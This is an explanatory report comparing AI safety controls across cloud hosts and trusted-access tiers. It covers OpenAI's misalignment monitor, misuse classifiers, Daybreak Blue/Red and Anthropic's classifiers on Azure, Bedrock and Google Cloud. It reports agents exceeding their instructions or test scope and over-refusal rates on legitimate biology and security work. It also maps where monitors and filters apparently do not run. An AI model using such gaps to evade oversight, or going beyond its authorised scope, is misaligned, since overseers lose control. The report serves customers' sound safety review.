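Software may still review prompts and answers as the customer sends or receives them. If it finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access. Microsoft may also ask the customer to accept human review again to reduce the risk of future restrictions.

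Microsoft warns that without human review, detection of potential abuse "may be less accurate". This could mean more false alarms and more missed attacks, because reviewers can correct both kinds of mistake. A security company that tests its clients' networks might then find it harder to show that its unusual requests are legitimate.

Modified abuse monitoring isn't the same as zero data retention. Azure's version of the Responses API, for instance, still stores message history so that a conversation can continue. The history stays in the customer's Azure account, and the customer can delete it at any time. A firm that needs to avoid all storage has to check each feature it uses.

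Customers can check for themselves whether abuse-monitoring storage is off. The "JSON view" link on the resource's overview page in Azure shows a list of its technical settings. The list contains `ContentLogging` with the value `false` if storage is off, and has no such entry if storage is on. A hospital buying a product built on Azure could ask the supplier for a copy of this list, though it wouldn't show whether the content filters are on.

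Microsoft adds that some advanced models may have "more stringent criteria for turning off abuse monitoring", but doesn't name the models or give the criteria. Astra is an obvious candidate, since OpenAI rates its cyber risk as Critical, but Microsoft published this wording before Astra's release. A company that already has approval for an older model should ask whether the approval covers Astra before sending it confidential data.

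### Tracing OpenAI's claims about Astra

OpenAI's claims about its misalignment monitor and misuse classifiers hold on Azure only if someone runs those safeguards there.

In its launch post, Microsoft describes OpenAI's alignment work as "model-level" and says that Foundry adds identity checks, encryption, content filtering, monitoring and other controls. The post doesn't mention OpenAI's misuse classifiers or misalignment monitor, and OpenAI doesn't name Azure among the routes its monitor covers.

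The Responses API is especially easy to confuse because OpenAI and Azure each offer an API with that name. OpenAI lists its version as one of the monitored routes. Microsoft and OpenAI develop their APIs together, so a customer may be able to move its software between them with few changes. But Microsoft runs the Azure version, so the customer can't assume that the same monitor covers it.

Microsoft says the models it hosts on Azure don't interact with OpenAI's services. If so, OpenAI's own monitoring service and activation classifiers probably don't check Azure conversations. For similar checks, Microsoft would have to run copies of these tools itself or build its own.

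Microsoft could be doing this without announcing it. OpenAI has a strong reason to require safeguards from a company that offers a model with Critical cyber risk to all its customers, and their contract could require them. The correct entry for both safeguards is therefore "not stated", with a note that OpenAI's test results for them shouldn't be applied to Azure.

For planning, a customer could start from the earlier calculation for Astra without a misuse classifier. Microsoft's jailbreak filter may improve on that result, but the customer would need test results to know by how much.

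Agents need separate protection. Microsoft's general monitoring tools can record what an agent does, but they may not recognise when it has gone beyond its instructions, or stop it. Microsoft advises customers to limit an agent's credentials and require human approval for consequential actions. Those controls matter more on Azure because customers there can't count on OpenAI to stop an agent automatically.

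### Claude follows Anthropic's rules

Claude appears in the same Foundry catalogue and on the same Azure bill as Azure Direct Models, but it isn't one of them. Microsoft says Anthropic runs the model and is the data processor, the company that handles customers' text on their behalf. Microsoft Learn refers customers to Anthropic's documents for questions about storage and screening for harmful content.

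Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options. Every Claude model in Foundry can run on Anthropic's infrastructure, and some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models can also run on Azure's. Anthropic operates the service in both cases. Fable and Mythos run only on Anthropic's infrastructure, even when a customer orders them through Azure.

The same document gives Claude customers evidence, which Astra customers lack, that the developer's safety systems run when the model is hosted on Azure. Anthropic says that its systems flag content for its own review and produce safety classifier scores. It doesn't say which kinds of misuse the classifiers cover or whether they block answers immediately, so customers still can't assume that they match the filters in Anthropic's own products.

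Sources disagree about where the flagged text goes. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), published in July, concluded that the text could leave Azure for Anthropic to review. By late November, Anthropic said it stored flagged prompts and answers on Azure infrastructure and sent classifier scores and other records without the text to its own systems. The newer description is the better guide, but it applies only to the Azure-hosted option.

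Microsoft offers zero data retention for Claude in Foundry, but Anthropic's stricter retention rule for Fable and Mythos still applies. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reports that Anthropic keeps Fable 5 prompts and answers for up to two years if its classifiers flag them. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* describes Microsoft's own concerns about how much of its confidential data would remain available for review.

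According to Microsoft Learn, Anthropic decides who gets access to Mythos and gives priority to defensive cybersecurity, so Microsoft's approval for modified filters wouldn't be enough to get it.

| Job | OpenAI models on Azure | Claude on Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Default filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm | Microsoft | Not stated |
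| Filters for cyber and biological misuse | Not stated | Anthropic runs safety classifiers, but the subjects are not stated |
| Stopping an agent that exceeds its instructions | Not stated | Not stated |
| Reviewing flagged text | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Approving reduced data retention | Microsoft | Anthropic's rules apply |

The second row matters to a company that switches models within Foundry. Microsoft documents its default filters for Azure OpenAI models, so a homework app that moves from Astra to Claude could lose the filter that was blocking bullying. Microsoft says Foundry can block a Claude agent's responses when they break a customer's rules, but the app's developer should set up and test those rules before the switch.

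## Checking models hosted on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud

Amazon Bedrock offers content filters similar to Azure's, but the customer has to set them up, so a homework app that moves from Azure to Bedrock can't count on a default filter to catch bullying. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs Bedrock, also uses a separate system to look for abuse, which is easy to confuse with these filters. On Google Cloud, the rules depend more on the model, because Google monitors Gemini differently from the Claude and OpenAI models it also sells.

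### Guardrails and abuse detection on Bedrock

Bedrock Guardrails is the system customers control. They choose and adjust content filters, then save the result as a guardrail, which they can test with or without a model. The filter categories include misconduct and prompt attacks. Guardrails can also find and remove personal information in prompts and answers. Customers can use them to check text from models that run outside Bedrock, so a company with one chatbot on Bedrock and another on Azure could apply the same filters to both.

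As with Azure, a buyer should ask the supplier for its filter settings. On Bedrock, the buyer should also ask the supplier to confirm that the product applies the guardrail to every request.

AWS runs its own abuse detection to find customers who break its rules or the AI developer's. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says AWS "may use" automated systems for this, which doesn't commit it to checking every request. If AWS finds a possible violation, it can email the customer to ask how they use Bedrock. It may suspend customers who break the rules or don't reply, so a small company could lose its service because the account's email address belongs to someone who has left.

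The one immediate block AWS describes is for apparent child sexual abuse material in images. If AWS detects such material, it may reject the request with a `ValidationException` error. It may also store the image, review it and report it to the authorities.

Suppose someone uses a product built on Bedrock to ask for code to break into a hospital's network. The model's trained refusal should still apply, and a guardrail might block the request if the customer has set one up. AWS's abuse detection might also flag the request, but AWS doesn't promise that the detection would stop the answer.

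Abuse detection can also flag people who are doing nothing wrong. AWS acknowledges that these safety mechanisms can't distinguish malicious intent from legitimate work, such as a police analyst reading threats.

### What AWS stores and who can read it

In June 2026, AWS still described abuse detection on Bedrock as fully automated. It said that nobody reviewed prompts or answers and that Bedrock didn't store them, although AWS might share classifier statistics with the model's developer. Guides that repeat this description are now out of date for some models.

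By November, AWS was keeping some traffic for up to 30 days. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, which software analyses later. The exceptions are four gpt-oss models, from a family that OpenAI lets anyone download. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all prompts and answers, and its staff may review flagged ones. It doesn't share the stored text with OpenAI or Anthropic. The newer page doesn't cover classifier statistics, so a customer that wants to keep those from the developer as well would need to ask AWS whether it shares them.

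AWS's *Data retention* applies the same requirement to Fable 5.2 but says more broadly that AWS may review Fable traffic "on any request". A law firm should plan for this broader review until AWS confirms that its staff read only flagged text.

Customers control storage through a data retention mode:

- **`none`** stops AWS from storing prompts or answers.
- **`default`** follows the rules for the particular model.
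- **`aws_review`** lets AWS store text and have its staff review it, if the model requires that.

If a customer chooses `none` and then calls a model that requires storage, Bedrock rejects the request. A hospital that calls such a model by mistake will therefore get an error instead of unknowingly leaving patient data with AWS. But the setting covers only one AWS region, so choosing `none` in Ohio does not affect requests processed in Frankfurt.

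The Responses API on Bedrock has a separate `store` setting that could mislead customers. Turning it off stops the customer from retrieving an answer later, but AWS may still keep a copy for safety review. Only the `none` mode guarantees that AWS stores nothing.

A customer can also look up a model's `allowed_modes` through Bedrock's newer endpoint, `bedrock-mantle`. For Claude Opus 4.8, the list includes `none`, and AWS says it won't retain that model's traffic for review even in a project that also uses Fable. Anthropic's own API is less flexible, because turning on Fable there removes zero data retention from every model in the workspace.

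When Fable 5 launched in June, AWS required customers to let AWS share their data with the model's developer. AWS now calls that setting a legacy option and says it doesn't share content with developers, whichever mode a customer chooses.

InfoQ (2026) warned in June that a company's existing security tools for Bedrock might not detect a change to the retention mode, so an employee could allow storage without the security team knowing. AWS lets organisations prevent this with a policy that blocks particular modes across all their accounts.

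### Do Anthropic's safeguards run on Bedrock?

The main safeguard to check for in Claude is Anthropic's set of real-time weapons classifiers. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that its generally released models come with safeguards that include classifiers. That should cover the Claude models AWS sells to the public, but the statement is general and would be stronger evidence if it named Bedrock.

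Anthropic's 2025 safeguards plan addresses cloud hosts more directly. The plan follows Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which requires the company to document how a model meets the criteria even in a partner's environment "that may have a different set of safeguards". Anthropic said it had documented this internally but wouldn't publish the details, citing confidentiality. It also planned to check whether it could still provide real-time classifiers on each product surface, and to test whether its safeguards performed consistently across them.

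The standard is still relevant to newer models, since Anthropic says it released Claude Opus 5.5 with ASL-3 protections. So Claude on Bedrock probably has either the weapons classifiers or a substitute that Anthropic considers good enough. A customer can't tell which, because the standard allows a partner's safeguards to differ.

Bedrock keeps each developer's models in accounts that AWS owns and operates, and the developers can't access those accounts. So if Anthropic's classifiers check requests there, AWS is probably running them.

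A general statement from Anthropic also can't rule out a mistake on one route. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes such a mistake on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers didn't run there from May 2025 to April 2026, because a setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms.

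Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, and the platforms weren't cloud hosts or another way for customers to reach its models. But it concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about. A customer that depends on the weapons classifiers should therefore ask for written confirmation, naming Bedrock and the exact model, that they are in place.

The evidence is clearer for monitoring over time, which depends on the model a customer chooses. AWS stores and analyses Fable traffic, and its staff may review what the software flags. For Opus 4.8, AWS may still run automated detection, but it has no stored conversations to search later.

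Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets eligible customers keep Fable data in their own storage, could make monitoring more consistent across access routes. Anthropic says customers on the three large clouds will get "equivalent controls". That promise covers how stored data is held and reviewed, so it isn't evidence that the same classifiers block requests in real time on every cloud.

The same limitation applies to Anthropic's claim, made at the launch of Fable 5.1, that its newest cyber safeguards wrongly block harmless requests 60% less often than before. Anthropic said this was partly because customers may now use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. AWS says Fable 5.1 has extra retention, review and access policies wherever companies offer it, but that doesn't establish that Bedrock has the updated cyber filter. A security company should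 try some of its own permitted work on Bedrock before relying on the 60% figure.

Although AWS runs the models, Anthropic influences who can use them. According to InfoQ, AWS announced on 12 June that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users, citing a US export control directive. Fable 5 is back in AWS's documentation, but a customer that depends on one model risks losing access if the developer asks the host to remove it.

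### OpenAI's models on Bedrock

AWS publishes "model cards" for models on Bedrock. These are product specifications that list prices and supported features, and they are different from developers' system cards. AWS's *Daybreak Red* is the model card for GPT-5.6 Cyber, an OpenAI model for finding software vulnerabilities and reproducing exploits.

The model is available only in AWS's Ohio region and only through the Responses API on the `bedrock-mantle` endpoint. Bedrock's other endpoint, `bedrock-runtime`, doesn't support it. Customers can't fine-tune it on Bedrock, so they can't weaken its refusals that way. But the card lists support for tools that run on AWS's servers, so the model can take actions as well as write text.

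A customer must be approved for OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity and then get approval for access through its AWS account team. The card doesn't mention misuse classifiers or a misalignment monitor, so it doesn't show whether either runs on this route.

Under its abuse detection rules, AWS keeps OpenAI traffic that a classifier has flagged, so a classifier must be checking that traffic. AWS doesn't specify whether the classifier is its own or OpenAI's, which subjects it covers, or whether it can block answers as well as flag them. This is too little evidence to assume that OpenAI's two-tier misuse filter works the same way on Bedrock.

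There is even less reason to assume that OpenAI's misalignment monitor covers GPT-5.6 Cyber on Bedrock, since OpenAI introduced the monitor with Astra, a newer model. If the monitor does check agents on Bedrock, AWS would probably have to run it, because model developers can't access the accounts where their models are hosted.

For planning, a company with an OpenAI agent on Bedrock should assume, as on Azure, that nobody else will stop the agent automatically.

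### Gemini's filters and monitoring on Google Cloud

Google now calls Vertex AI the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, but many older guides use the former name. The platform offers Gemini and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

Customers can change the thresholds of Gemini's content filters. Setting a category to `BLOCK_NONE` stops its filter from blocking anything. Google recommends turning off the filters when a company uses Gemini to moderate content, because a filter that blocks abusive messages would prevent the model from judging them. Customers can't adjust the filter for child sexual abuse material.

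A customer that wants a particular threshold should set it. A customer that relies on the default has to check the default for its exact Gemini model, and check again before each upgrade. For example, the homework app's developer could choose a strict setting for harassment, then send abusive test messages to make sure the filter works.

These filters are separate from abuse monitoring, so a customer that sets every adjustable category to `BLOCK_NONE` still has to follow Google's usage rules. Google Cloud uses automated classifiers to detect violations. If the classifiers find suspicious activity that needs investigation, Google may store the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read the flagged ones. Google may then ask the customer for an explanation and can suspend its access if the problem continues.

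Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a contract separate from Google's standard online terms, are exempt from this prompt logging by default. Google's classifiers presumably still check their use, but reviewers would have no stored prompts to examine.

Google has changed this exemption. In 2025, Google Cloud also exempted customers with invoiced billing accounts and let others apply to opt out. It still mentioned an opt-out request in August 2026, but the late-November rules for most Gemini models mention only the Master Agreement. A company that relies on an older exemption should ask Google whether it still applies.

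Google has different rules for one version of Gemini, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). It may log both prompts and answers for up to 30 days, inside the customer's own environment. Google's software can turn the text into anonymised "shingles", which are usually short, overlapping fragments used to find similar passages. Customers with a Master Agreement are exempt from human review of these logs, but customers on the standard terms aren't.

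### Claude and OpenAI models on Google Cloud

Google designates some models from other developers "Advanced AI" and has a stricter system for them. It stores all prompts to these models and their answers for up to 30 days, even if no classifier has flagged them. The group includes every version of Claude Fable and Mythos and of OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna.

Google says both it and the AI developers use automated tools, including safety classifiers, to analyse the logged data. AWS gives weaker evidence that developers' own monitoring tools run on a cloud host. But Google is describing how stored conversations are analysed, which doesn't establish that Anthropic's or OpenAI's classifiers can block a harmful answer before the user sees it.

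The storage rules could affect what each host notices. In the earlier example, someone used three harmless-looking requests to prepare an attack on hospital staff. If the requests went to Astra on Bedrock and no classifier flagged any of them, AWS wouldn't keep their text. Google would keep all three, so its software could connect them later. Google doesn't specify how well its tools find such patterns, but AWS would have no text to compare.

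This reduces customers' privacy. For Advanced AI models, Google's employees may read flagged prompts, and customers can't use their own encryption keys to protect the logs. The Master Agreement exemption appears in the rules for Gemini, so a bank shouldn't assume it also covers Claude Fable. For some models, a customer can get zero data retention, which exempts a project from the Advanced AI rules, if the model's developer approves.

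Before anyone can use these models in a Google Cloud project, an administrator has to accept Google's Advanced AI Safety Addendum for that project. Companies can and should limit which employees have permission to do this, because a single acceptance on behalf of the whole organisation could allow Google to store confidential prompts.

The rules are less clear for other Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 and later, and Sonnet 5 and later, count as Advanced AI only when a customer uses them through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which is for approved security work. Google says all other use is outside the addendum, so an ordinary customer of Claude Opus 5.5 shouldn't expect the full 30-day logging. Google doesn't clearly explain what monitoring applies instead, but it says it uses the monitoring on the page to enforce Anthropic's terms, so ordinary use of Opus may still be monitored.

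Google's documentation also conflicts with the earlier account that data stays with Google when a customer uses Fable on Google Cloud. In late November, Google still said that customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must allow it to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. This wording may be outdated, since it doesn't mention the later versions and AWS has already dropped a similar requirement. A hospital should get a written answer from Google before sending patient data to any Fable model.

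Gemini's adjustable filters also may not apply to Claude or OpenAI models. As on Azure, a company that switches models should ask which content filters still apply and rerun its test messages.

### The Gemini API and the Gemini app

Developers can also reach Gemini through the Gemini API, which has its own rules. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, automated systems scan use of this API for violations such as hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Google's Trust and Safety Team also manually checks projects that repeatedly show suspicious activity.

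These rules cover the Gemini API and Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out the models. The Master Agreement exemption on Google Cloud may not apply there, even for the same Gemini model.

They also don't show how Google monitors the consumer Gemini app. Under the API rules, Google checks each project for suspicious activity, and one project may serve thousands of people.

Lipphardt and colleagues found that Gemini moderated sensitive statements differently on the web and through the API, though their comparison can't identify which filter or instruction caused the difference. The finding is a further reason not to treat the two as equivalent, so a parent or school considering the app should look for Google's rules for the app itself.

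The table is current as of late November 2026. The last column lists questions for the host or developer, and an entry there doesn't mean the safeguard is missing.

| Host and models | Who filters | Who monitors use | What the customer can change | Still unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock: Claude Fable | Customer, through Guardrails; Anthropic's classifiers probably run | AWS software, with staff review | Guardrails; zero data retention if eligible | Which Anthropic classifiers run and what they block |
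| Bedrock: Claude Opus 4.8 | Customer, through Guardrails; Anthropic's classifiers probably run | AWS may use automated detection | Guardrails; retention mode | Which Anthropic classifiers run and what they block |
| Bedrock: most OpenAI models | Customer, through Guardrails; a classifier flags some traffic | AWS software, using flagged traffic | Guardrails; zero data retention with approval | Who supplies the classifier, whether it blocks, and whether a misalignment monitor runs |
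| Google Cloud: most Gemini models | Google | Google software; staff may review prompts from customers on standard terms | Thresholds for adjustable categories | How much suspicious activity leads to logging |
| Google Cloud: Claude Fable and Mythos | Not stated | Google's and Anthropic's software; Google staff may review flagged prompts | Zero data retention with Anthropic's approval | Whether classifiers block in real time; whether Anthropic receives text from newer versions |
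| Google Cloud: Claude Opus 5.5, ordinary use | Not stated | Not clearly stated | Not stated | Which filters and monitoring apply outside the Cyber Verification Program |
| Google Cloud: Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | Not stated | Google's and OpenAI's software; Google staff may review flagged prompts | Zero data retention, if OpenAI offers and approves it | Whether OpenAI's misuse filters and misalignment monitor run |
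| Gemini API | Google | Google software, then manual checks | Thresholds for adjustable categories | Whether the Gemini app has the same monitoring |

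## Checking which customers get looser safeguards

Two customers can use the same model through the same access route but have different safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic relax some restrictions for customers they have vetted, and OpenAI tightens them for accounts it considers risky. A test result for a named model may therefore describe a configuration most customers can't get.

OpenAI's trusted access programme for security work is Daybreak, also known as Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's August post, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), introduced two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders, who might use it to review code, study malware or check that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for more advanced work, such as developing exploits or attacking a company's systems with its permission.

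### What Blue and Red unlock

OpenAI said that, at launch, Blue removed the system-level safeguards that screen cyber requests to GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model itself, including its trained refusals, unchanged. Red also gives access to specialist models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further, partly to make it refuse less.

OpenAI's Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate measures how often a model carries out requests for advanced offensive work, such as bypassing a login. Sol completed 1.5% of these requests by default and 2.0% with Blue, so its training blocked nearly all of them even without the outer checks. GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%.

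Approval doesn't remove every safeguard. OpenAI warns in its current help pages that the model may still refuse an approved customer's request, or a separate system may block, slow or reroute it. The Astra system card adds that OpenAI still monitors trusted users and blocks the highest-risk kinds of help.

What each tier unlocks also depends on the model. The table shows OpenAI's terms at the end of November 2026.

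| Model | No Daybreak access | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
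| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Blue currently offers less on the newer models. A security team with Blue that upgrades from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol goes back to standard safeguards, and might wrongly conclude that the new model is more cautious.

### What the Astra figures measure

The Astra card reports that Astra completed 2.4% of proof-of-concept exploit tasks by default and 92% with Blue. These exploits demonstrate that an attacker could use a flaw. In cyber red-teaming, which means simulating an attack to test defences, its completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. OpenAI reports that Astra with Blue also completed every task that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws.

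The low default scores mostly reflect the safeguards, not a lack of skill. Astra got full marks on a separate exploit development benchmark, although OpenAI suspects the model's earlier exposure to some of the flaws inflated its score.

Even with Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests measured by the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. On its own, this figure could make Blue seem to change almost nothing, just as the 92% could make it seem to remove nearly all of Astra's limits.

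Most Blue customers can't get the 92% result from Astra, because OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on for them. OpenAI hints at this in the card just before the figures, where it says that it is starting with a limited set of organisations and "full production cyber safeguards". The Blue figures for Astra therefore probably apply only to customers in organisations that also have Red approval.

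OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue customers. Until it does, they can learn more from the card's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which Blue does unlock. Sol's completion rate rose from 5% to 90% for proof-of-concept exploits and from 8% to 66% for red-teaming.

In November, OpenAI also reported results for Astra with Blue on a test called RemoteExploitBench. Astra refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Astra's refusals could have come from the standard safeguards or from limits that Blue never lifts. Either way, the 92% is a poor predictor of how "Astra with Blue" will respond to a different kind of task.

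The card's figures also matter to customers outside Daybreak. If Blue works on Astra as it did on Sol at launch, OpenAI's outer checks, rather than Astra's training, block most requests for proof-of-concept exploits. An ordinary customer's results on a cloud host without equivalent checks might then be closer to 92% than to 2.4%, which is a strong reason to ask a host which cyber filters it runs.

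### Who qualifies, and where approval applies

Individuals applying for Blue must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key. A passkey stored on a phone isn't enough. Individuals can't currently apply for Red.

A company administrator must submit the application, and a single application covers ChatGPT, Codex and the API. OpenAI may ask about the company's security expertise and planned work. Buying a large contract doesn't guarantee approval. Daybreak isn't available in every region. To use GPT-6 Cyber, a Red customer needs separate approval and must send its API requests from approved network addresses.

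OpenAI says approval for Blue applies only to a particular person or service, in a particular workspace or API project, using a particular model and product surface. An engineer whose employer has Blue would still get standard safeguards on a personal ChatGPT account.

Even within that scope, an administrator must first enable Daybreak for a user or an API project. In the Codex app, the user then switches it on before making a request. On the API, the customer's software should name the tier in its `access_programs.cyber` setting. If the software omits this when it calls GPT-6.1 Terra, the request gets standard safeguards. In Chat Completions, Terra always has standard safeguards, regardless of the customer's approval. An ordinary answer doesn't prove that Daybreak is on, so a team comparing two models should check these settings first.

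Companies can't pass Daybreak access on to their customers. A firm that sells a code-scanning product can use Blue to find flaws in its own software, but it can't build the product on Blue. OpenAI directs firms that want to build products on Blue to a separate partner programme. A supplier's approval therefore doesn't necessarily change the safeguards in the product it sells.

OpenAI has relaxed one precaution against this. In June 2026, it told customers to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for internal security work. A company can now enable Daybreak for selected internal projects while its other projects serve the public. This is much more convenient, but an administrator who picks the wrong project could give a public product looser safeguards.

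### When OpenAI makes safeguards stricter

OpenAI also trained Astra with a more cautious refusal boundary for cyber requests, which OpenAI can turn on for accounts it considers higher risk. Astra then refuses most dual-use requests (those that could help either a defender or an attacker), which it would normally allow. OpenAI trained a similar boundary for biology.

This behaviour is part of the model, but someone has to decide when to turn it on, so it doesn't carry over to other routes as simply as an ordinary trained refusal does. OpenAI can't see customers' prompts on Azure, so Microsoft would have to identify the risky accounts and apply the setting. Whether Microsoft does this is not stated.

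A legitimate security researcher could end up with the stricter setting, because their job may involve the repeated exploit-chaining that raises an account's risk level. OpenAI acknowledges that account-level enforcement is a "coarse tool" and may prompt the researcher to apply for trusted access. When someone gets many more refusals than a colleague on the same product, a stricter account setting may be the reason.

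### Access for biologists

OpenAI's separate programme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, lets vetted life-sciences organisations get some higher-risk help with legitimate work, under continued monitoring. Because the programme is for organisations, a biologist who works alone may not have an equivalent to Daybreak Blue.

The Astra card offers some evidence that biologists might need looser safeguards. For one test, scientists with PhDs wrote questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures they had used themselves. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% with refusals counted as correct, so it declined to fully answer about 15% of the questions. Some of this caution may be justified, since the subjects included virology. But in another test, Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, twice GPT-5.6 Sol's rate.

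Approval may not remove every refusal, because OpenAI describes the programme as relaxing the extra restrictions that its monitors enforce, and Astra's trained refusals could remain. The card also has no before-and-after figures for biology like the ones for Blue. A laboratory should try a sample of its normal work before planning a project around the programme.

### Anthropic's two names for one model

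Anthropic sells the same model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, each with different safeguards, which makes the difference easier to see. OpenAI uses the name Astra whether or not a customer gets fewer refusals, so the reader has to find the configuration in a note or a help page.

Not every exception has its own model name. Customers in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program use Opus and Sonnet models under their usual names, so a security company's experience with Claude Opus may not match an ordinary customer's.

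Anthropic made exceptions before it introduced Fable and Mythos. Anthropic says in its 2025 safeguards report that it manually vetted the customers it exempted from its weapons classifiers, checking whether each organisation was genuine, complied with its policies and had good information security. Anthropic's standard required other controls that gave equivalent assurance, which could include monitoring, stored logs and an incident response plan.

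The same report shows that stricter classifiers can block more of biologists' legitimate questions. Anthropic retrained a test classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thought it could reduce these false alarms by adding harmless biology questions to the training data, so its current classifiers may do better.

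These terms are too old to show who qualifies for an exemption now. Anthropic prioritizes defensive cybersecurity when it grants access to Mythos, and that priority may not help a vaccine laboratory. A laboratory that had an exemption in 2025 should get written confirmation, naming the model and the access route, that the exemption still applies.

### Do the benefits justify the risks?

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many cyber defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Refusals can matter most in an emergency. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio as saying that the site's responders couldn't use frontier models during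 the incident.

Goller says Blue fixes this gap, but it does so only for companies OpenAI has already approved, since a company under attack may not have time to wait for its application to be reviewed. Security teams that might need Blue are better off applying before an incident.

Looser safeguards have also helped people fix software. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as high severity. Mozilla soon began fixing them. In a separate project, the model developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. These results are good evidence that looser safeguards help defenders, but they also show how valuable a stolen Red account could be.

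Many defenders may not need Red. According to OpenAI's own post, GPT-5.6 Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of finding flaws and writing reports about them, although Infosecurity Magazine reported that Cyber beat OpenAI's other models at every task. OpenAI can therefore keep Red small without denying most security teams the best model for their work.

Some researchers think Blue is too limited, because anyone, including attackers, can download open-weight models and use them with the guardrails removed (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch). This is a good argument for allowing work that those models already do well. The argument is weaker for Astra, because relaxing its safeguards could give attackers abilities that open-weight models lack.

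OpenAI says it corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised and told those users to apply again, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access. It doesn't say how many accounts were affected, or that anyone misused them. The case still shows that one fault can put several approvals in doubt at once.

Rare mistakes also add up in a large programme. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. If 5,000 people had access and OpenAI had wrongly approved one in a thousand, five people would have looser safeguards by mistake.

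An attacker could instead take over an account that OpenAI was right to approve, a threat OpenAI lists in the Astra card. Anthropic considered the same threat in 2025 and judged it unlikely, partly because it monitored how exempt customers used its models.

Physical security keys make it much harder to break into an individual's account, but they don't protect an API key that a developer accidentally publishes. OpenAI's requirement to use security keys applies to individual approvals, while companies go through a separate process. The list of approved network addresses should stop most outsiders from using a stolen API key, but OpenAI describes that requirement only for GPT-6 Cyber. A company with Blue should therefore limit its number of approved projects and replace any API key that might have leaked.

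A trusted customer can also cause harm by accident if its agent attacks a system outside the agreed scope of a security test. OpenAI says in its November announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, that it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. In tests without an extra deployment prompt, the model avoided out-of-scope services 99.93% of the time. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which every Red organisation can still use, did so 94.49% of the time, so it went out of scope in about one test in 18.

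Approved customers still have to set those boundaries themselves. OpenAI advises companies to check each proposed action against the agreed scope before the agent carries it out, and to stop the agent if that check isn't available. Companies should also keep the agent away from production systems, so that a mistake in a security test can't damage a service people depend on.

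## Checking protections for users under 18

OpenAI also changes ChatGPT's safeguards according to a user's age. It turns on protections for minors once it recognises, through the ChatGPT account, that a user is under 18, so users don't have to apply for them, unlike security researchers, who apply for Daybreak. A teenager who uses the same model through a homework app or a talking toy depends on the company that built that product for protection.

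### How ChatGPT decides who is a minor

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users who give an age from 13 to 17 automatically get the teen version of the app. So do users whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18, even if they signed up with an adult's date of birth.

According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the software may consider the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long it has existed. The prediction can change, so an account that began in the adult version can later move to the teen one.

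If the software mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult keeps their account and receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. An outside company, Persona, asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If Persona confirms that the person is 18 or older, ChatGPT removes the teen protections. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but not the images.

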